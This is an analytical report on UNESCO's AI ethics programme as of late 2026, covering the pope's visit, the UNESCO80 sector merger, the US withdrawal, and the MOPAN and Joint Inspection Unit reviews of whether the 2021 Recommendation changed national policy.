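Pope Leo XIV visited UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 25 September 2026, the first pope to do so since John Paul II in 1980. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, Leo argued that AI can find correlations in data but cannot answer what life means, and warned that society had come to judge people by their efficiency. In his view, people call machines intelligent while they discard other people. Kabanza (2026), in *Le pape Léon XIV à l’UNESCO*, read the speech as an appeal to preserve what is human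 in a world upset by wars, AI and the mass circulation of information.

El-Enany hoped the pope's visit would begin a solid partnership to protect human dignity. He also called it a political message in defence of multilateralism while UNESCO was losing members. The speech gave UNESCO's AI work more publicity than a readiness assessment is likely to get. It added no new duty or programme to the Recommendation, and it could influence national policy only if governments took up the pope's argument.

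### UNESCO80 and the merger of the science sectors

UNESCO80, the reform programme begun under El-Enany, affects the AI work mainly through the merger of the natural sciences sector with the social and human sciences sector. The social and human sciences sector, which Ramos led when states negotiated the Recommendation, has run the AI ethics programme from the start.

There is a reasonable case for joining them. AI and neurotechnology are both scientific and ethical subjects, and governments often give them to the same ministry. Chile's science ministry, for example, helped run the country's readiness assessment. A single sector could deal with such a ministry through one team.

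The risk is that AI ethics gets less attention from senior staff. It was one of the most prominent subjects in a small sector, but in the larger one it must compete with long-established programmes on water, the oceans and biodiversity. A formal merger also does not guarantee that people will work together. JIU (2026), a review by the UN system's independent inspectors, found that UNESCO's earlier consolidation of its administrative functions had not yet produced strategic integration.

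It is unclear how many AI ethics posts the merged sector will keep, or whether the programme will still have its own budget line. Those two decisions would show more about the programme's future than El-Enany's speeches do. Readiness assessments depend on UNESCO staff, so countries halfway through one would soon notice staff cuts.

El-Enany's reform has political support, at least from his own country. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, received him on 23 November 2026, during El-Enany's first official visit to Egypt since taking office. Sisi praised the progress of UNESCO's institutional and administrative reform, according to فيتو's *رسائل السيسي لمدير اليونسكو* (2026), and said it should help the organisation respond to member states' development priorities, especially those of developing countries. Most countries with readiness assessments are developing countries, so this priority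 need not hurt the AI programme.

### The cost of the American withdrawal

The United States and one other member state leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The Trump administration accuses UNESCO of bias against Israel and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. The United States contributed about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget in 2025, according to a news article reproduced in *New Unesco chief* (melissa-on-the-road, 2025). That funding ends halfway through the two-year budget that the General Conference approved in Samarkand.

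That is a serious cut, but much smaller than the 22 per cent UNESCO lost in 2011, partly because of Azoulay's efforts to find other sources of money. The AI programme is also evidence that UNESCO can work without American contributions. UNESCO produced the Recommendation and the first assessment tools while the United States was not a member.

The effect of the American withdrawal on UNESCO's AI ethics work will depend on how each part is funded. Outside donors paid for most of the readiness assessments. The McGovern Foundation is American but private, so the government's departure does not end its support. Staff in Paris depend more on the regular budget, which will lose the American share. UNESCO could therefore have donors for new assessments but too few people to supervise them.

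The political damage may be larger. Many of the companies El-Enany wants to bring into the debate are American, and from January 2027 their government will have no vote on UNESCO's standards or budget. It could still send observers, as it did to the 2021 negotiations. But an observer has less reason than a member to promote the Recommendation at home, and the current administration has shown no wish to do so.

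The Recommendation's fifth anniversary fell on 23 November 2026, the day El-Enany met Sisi in Egypt. The headline from their meeting was about training for digital content creators and journalists, and preserving Egypt's radio and television archive. A list of the laws that governments had passed because of the Recommendation would have been a good way to mark the anniversary, but if UNESCO published one, it attracted little notice.

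## Outside assessments of the programme's impact

Two independent reviews examined how UNESCO performed under Azoulay. MOPAN (2025), a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, found strong progress since its previous assessment in 2019. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), by an inspector of the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), was more critical. Both reviews praised the AI ethics work in a few lines, but neither was designed to measure whether the work had changed laws or how anyone uses AI.

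| | MOPAN | Goitsemang |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | 21 governments, most of them donors to UNESCO | The JIU, as part of its 2025 programme |
| Evidence dates from | Mid-2018 to spring 2024 | Mainly April to August 2025, with the JIU's 2011 review as a baseline |
| Interviews | 73 meetings with 156 people | About 120 meetings with 149 people |
| Surveys | One, with 323 replies from partners (33%) | Five, including member states and staff |
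| Field evidence | Interviews with staff and partners of four offices | A visit to the Dakar office |

### MOPAN's assessment

MOPAN, working with the consultancy EY, rated UNESCO "satisfactory" on all twelve indicators. The highest score was 3.30 out of 4, for the organisation's structure and finances, and the lowest was 2.62, for its use of staff and money. The four indicators on results each scored 3.00. These scores cover everything UNESCO does, from tsunami monitoring to schools, so good work on education could have offset a weak AI programme.

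MOPAN credited UNESCO with "considerable foresight" for taking up AI early. It also used the Recommendation as an example of how UNESCO's standards influence policy. But its evidence was mostly activity: tools for applying the text, the Global Forum, and a Group of Friends with more than 80 member states. For other subjects, MOPAN cited legal changes such as media law reforms in several countries and a Tunisian law on science, technology and innovation, but it named none for AI.

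MOPAN reported that more than 12 member states, five of them in Africa, were "putting conditions in place" to implement the Recommendation, which is a step short of implementing it. UNESCO was counting about 50 countries as users of the readiness assessment at around that time. MOPAN did not name the states or explain what they had done, but the gap suggests that most of the countries in UNESCO's count had not got very far by the spring of 2024.

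MOPAN wrote that the Recommendation provided the elements for effective implementation "from the outset", including diagnostic tools and reporting mechanisms. This was generous, because the tools came later and the Recommendation leaves the form and timing of national reports open.

MOPAN's main criticism was that UNESCO mostly measured outputs, the things it produces, and had no indicators for outcomes, the changes that follow. A finished readiness assessment is an output, while a ministry's decision to stop using a discriminatory algorithm because of the assessment's advice would be an outcome. Some projects didn't state how their outputs were supposed to lead to outcomes, a gap MOPAN called the "missing middle". MOPAN had already raised the lack of outcome measurement in 2019.

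According to MOPAN, UNESCO's regular budget paid for no dedicated monitoring and evaluation staff in the programme sectors' executive offices or in the field. The central Evaluation Office was better funded, because each sector now had to transfer 3 per cent of its operational budget to it. This independent office could have evaluated the AI programme, but MOPAN cites no such evaluation in its passages on AI.

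### The Joint Inspection Unit's review

Goitsemang looked more closely at how Azoulay and her senior staff ran the organisation. He found weak coordination between headquarters, field offices and institutes, and a strained relationship between the leadership and the Executive Board. Several member states complained that Azoulay seldom attended Board meetings. Of 28 Board members who answered a survey, 67 per cent said that the leadership regularly withheld information from member states, and 43 per cent found the division of accountability unclear.

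Those answers come from fewer than half of the Board's 58 members, and Goitsemang treated survey answers as perceptions rather than established facts. MOPAN had also seen a problem in this relationship but put more of the blame on member states. It said they lobbied the Secretariat and interfered in operational decisions, which made it harder to hold the Secretariat responsible for results. The two accounts are compatible, since Goitsemang thought that mistrust of the leadership had drawn the governing bodies further into operational detail.

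The Board is supposed to check the Secretariat's claims about the AI programme. According to Goitsemang, the Board had only a manual system for following up its decisions, and the work of carrying them out was split among five sectors. A Board member would have had to piece together what had become of a promise on AI.

He also criticised UNESCO's strategic results report for 2024, describing it as an internal assessment with methodological limitations, including reliance on UNESCO's own reporting, weak outcome indicators and little outside validation. This report probably contains UNESCO's broadest claims about Chile and other countries' AI policies. If it does, his criticism is another reason to treat those claims cautiously. MOPAN, by contrast, welcomed the report as a more direct and compelling account of UNESCO's results. Both can be right, since a report can present results clearly without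 proving what caused them.

Even good evaluations had less influence than they should have. Goitsemang found that UNESCO did not yet systematically use their findings in its planning.

Goitsemang commented on AI ethics once, favourably. He listed it with world heritage and the protection of journalists as work that reflected UNESCO's "unique convening role and normative authority". He contrasted these with the basic sciences, where UNESCO increasingly overlapped with other UN agencies and had few measurable results. This supports keeping the AI programme, but the praise is for UNESCO's ability to bring governments together and set standards, and Goitsemang offered no evidence in that comment of what governments did afterwards.

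### What the management findings imply for AI

Some of the general findings, most clearly those on funding, probably apply to the AI programme, though neither review tested this. MOPAN found that all voluntary contributions to UNESCO came with restrictions on their use, and that staff hired with project money could stay only as long as the project lasted. Since donors paid for most of the readiness assessments, the specialists who knew a country best may have left before its government had time to act on their advice.

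The programme's funding was also modest. The social and human sciences sector, which ran the AI work alongside other programmes, received about $59 million over the two years 2022–2023, or 5.4 per cent of UNESCO's $1,091 million programme budget. Education received almost nine times as much. It is unreasonable to expect a programme with a share of that $59 million to transform AI policy in 70 countries, and UNESCO would have been wiser to claim less.

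Field offices were also short of staff. Goitsemang reported that UNESCO had filled only 56 per cent of its newly created posts by mid-2025. In his survey of field representatives, 73 per cent said they competed with other UN agencies for funding. They may well compete over AI, because the UN Development Programme runs its own AI readiness assessments. Governments that receive both agencies' assessments, and anyone evaluating them, will find it hard to tell which one influenced policy.

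The reviews show that UNESCO lacked the systems to find out whether the AI programme had failed. They don't show that it did, and it may have been better run than the rest of UNESCO.

### UNESCO's reply to the inspectors

The JIU distributed its report in March 2026, four months after El-Enany took office. UNESCO's *Management Response* accepted most of the criticism with little argument, and pointed out that the review had taken place "under the previous administration". Its main answer was that El-Enany's UNESCO80 reforms already covered many of the same aims. It promised, within available resources, a digital platform to track the governing bodies' decisions, and said the Director-General would attend Board sessions. UNESCO had also re-established a division to coordinate its field offices.

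UNESCO did less than the inspector had asked on one important recommendation. Goitsemang wanted an independent task force to review the whole organisation, including how it could achieve measurable impact. UNESCO replied that it had met the objective with an internal task team, which El-Enany had set up in December 2025 and whose work had led to UNESCO80. An internal team knows the organisation and can work faster, but it is less likely to conclude that a prominent programme has achieved little.

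The response does not discuss AI. Its most relevant promise is a working group, led by member states, to consider where UNESCO should concentrate its efforts. AI ethics should do well in that exercise, given what both reviews said about it. UNESCO agreed only to consider the inspector's 39 informal recommendations, which include much of the more detailed advice on budgeting and results.

The Executive Board discussed the report in April 2026 and asked for a consolidated progress report in the autumn of 2027. According to the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the Board also wants periodic reports that use a traffic-light system. The JIU presented the decision as proof of its own usefulness during its 60th anniversary, so its enthusiasm is probably somewhat exaggerated. The periodic reports could still make it harder for UNESCO to let a commitment lapse quietly, but they will track UNESCO's own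 reforms, not what governments do about AI.

### A voluntary text and self-assessment

Governments can ignore the Recommendation, which is the most obvious objection to it. The best reply is that a treaty would have reached far fewer of them. UNESCO's General Conference adopted a binding convention on recognising higher education qualifications in November 2019, but it entered into force only in March 2023 and had 30 ratifications by June 2024, according to MOPAN. In contrast, 193 states agreed to the AI Recommendation on the day it was adopted.

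This is a good defence of UNESCO's choice in 2021, when a strict treaty on AI would have had little chance of wide support, but a weaker defence of the results. States could easily agree to the Recommendation because it was not binding, so the number that adopted it is poor evidence of what they intended to do.

A related objection is that governments largely assess themselves. UNESCO can reply that officials are more likely to act on findings they helped to produce. MOPAN's review of past evaluations supports this reply, as it found that strong national ownership was crucial to whether the benefits of UNESCO's projects lasted. This is a good reason to involve officials in diagnosing problems and planning responses, but it does not make them good judges of whether the plan worked.

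UNESCO has some experience of challenging governments. A committee of its Executive Board hears individual complaints about human rights violations and takes them up with the state concerned. It considered 618 cases between 1978 and 2023 and reported positive results in 414, according to MOPAN. In more than half of those 414, governments released people before the end of their prison sentences. The committee also considers member states' reports on UNESCO's recommendations. It could examine reports on AI more critically if its members, which are governments, wanted it to.

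### Companies and their home states

The Recommendation has little direct influence over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, and the United States is about to leave UNESCO. China is a member and was the largest contributor to the regular budget in 2022–2023, at $105.3 million. Its support connects UNESCO to one of the two leading countries in AI, but neither review examined whether the Recommendation had changed Chinese law or the conduct of Chinese companies.

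UNESCO's best answer is that companies also have to deal with the countries where they sell. Public agencies there can refuse to buy a system that does badly in an ethical impact assessment, and regulators can enforce national law. This could work for a large buyer or several governments acting together. A small country that needs a foreign company's product has much less bargaining power, and most of the governments UNESCO helps are in that position.

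### The most capable systems

Another objection is that the Recommendation contains too little on systems that their developers might fail to control. Its principles of safety, security and human oversight apply to such systems, but don't specify what tests a government should require or when it should stop a release. The experts wrote their draft in 2020, when few governments were thinking about the problem.

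The reviewers did not fault UNESCO for this. MOPAN listed the dangers of AI as digital divides, algorithmic bias, disinformation, and threats to privacy and freedom of expression. Its praise for UNESCO's foresight therefore applies to work on those problems and is not evidence that the Recommendation prepared governments for more dangerous systems.

The best reply is that UNESCO should leave the testing of advanced models to bodies with the necessary engineers and legal powers. Goitsemang's warning that UNESCO was already trying to do too much with too little money gives this some support. The harms the Recommendation does address also remain serious for people denied a benefit or a job by an algorithm. But on this view the Recommendation is only one part of AI governance, which fits badly with El-Enany's offer to moderate the global debate on AI.

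### Binding law and newer UN bodies

Since 2021 other institutions have gone further than UNESCO. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted an AI treaty that binds the states that ratify it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States belongs to the General Assembly even when it is not a member of UNESCO.

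Similar wording is weak evidence that the Recommendation influenced these later measures. Its advice against social scoring resembles a ban in the AI Act, but the European Commission proposed that ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's member states adopted their text. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had already published principles on transparency and accountability in AI in 2019. A mention in the preamble of a later resolution would not prove much either, because diplomats routinely list earlier texts there. The clearest successor to the Recommendation is UNESCO's own text on neurotechnology.

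The programme is easier to defend on more modest grounds. UNESCO's assessments can help a government in Africa or South-East Asia work out which ministry should be responsible for AI, or whether its data protection law is adequate, which the AI Act does not do. They may also prepare a country to write binding rules of its own. UNESCO belongs to 117 UN country teams, which coordinate the work of UN agencies in a country, and could use them to get AI into national development plans. But Goitsemang found that UNESCO's participation was often sporadic or absent where it had no permanent office, and that those plans frequently left out the subjects it works on.
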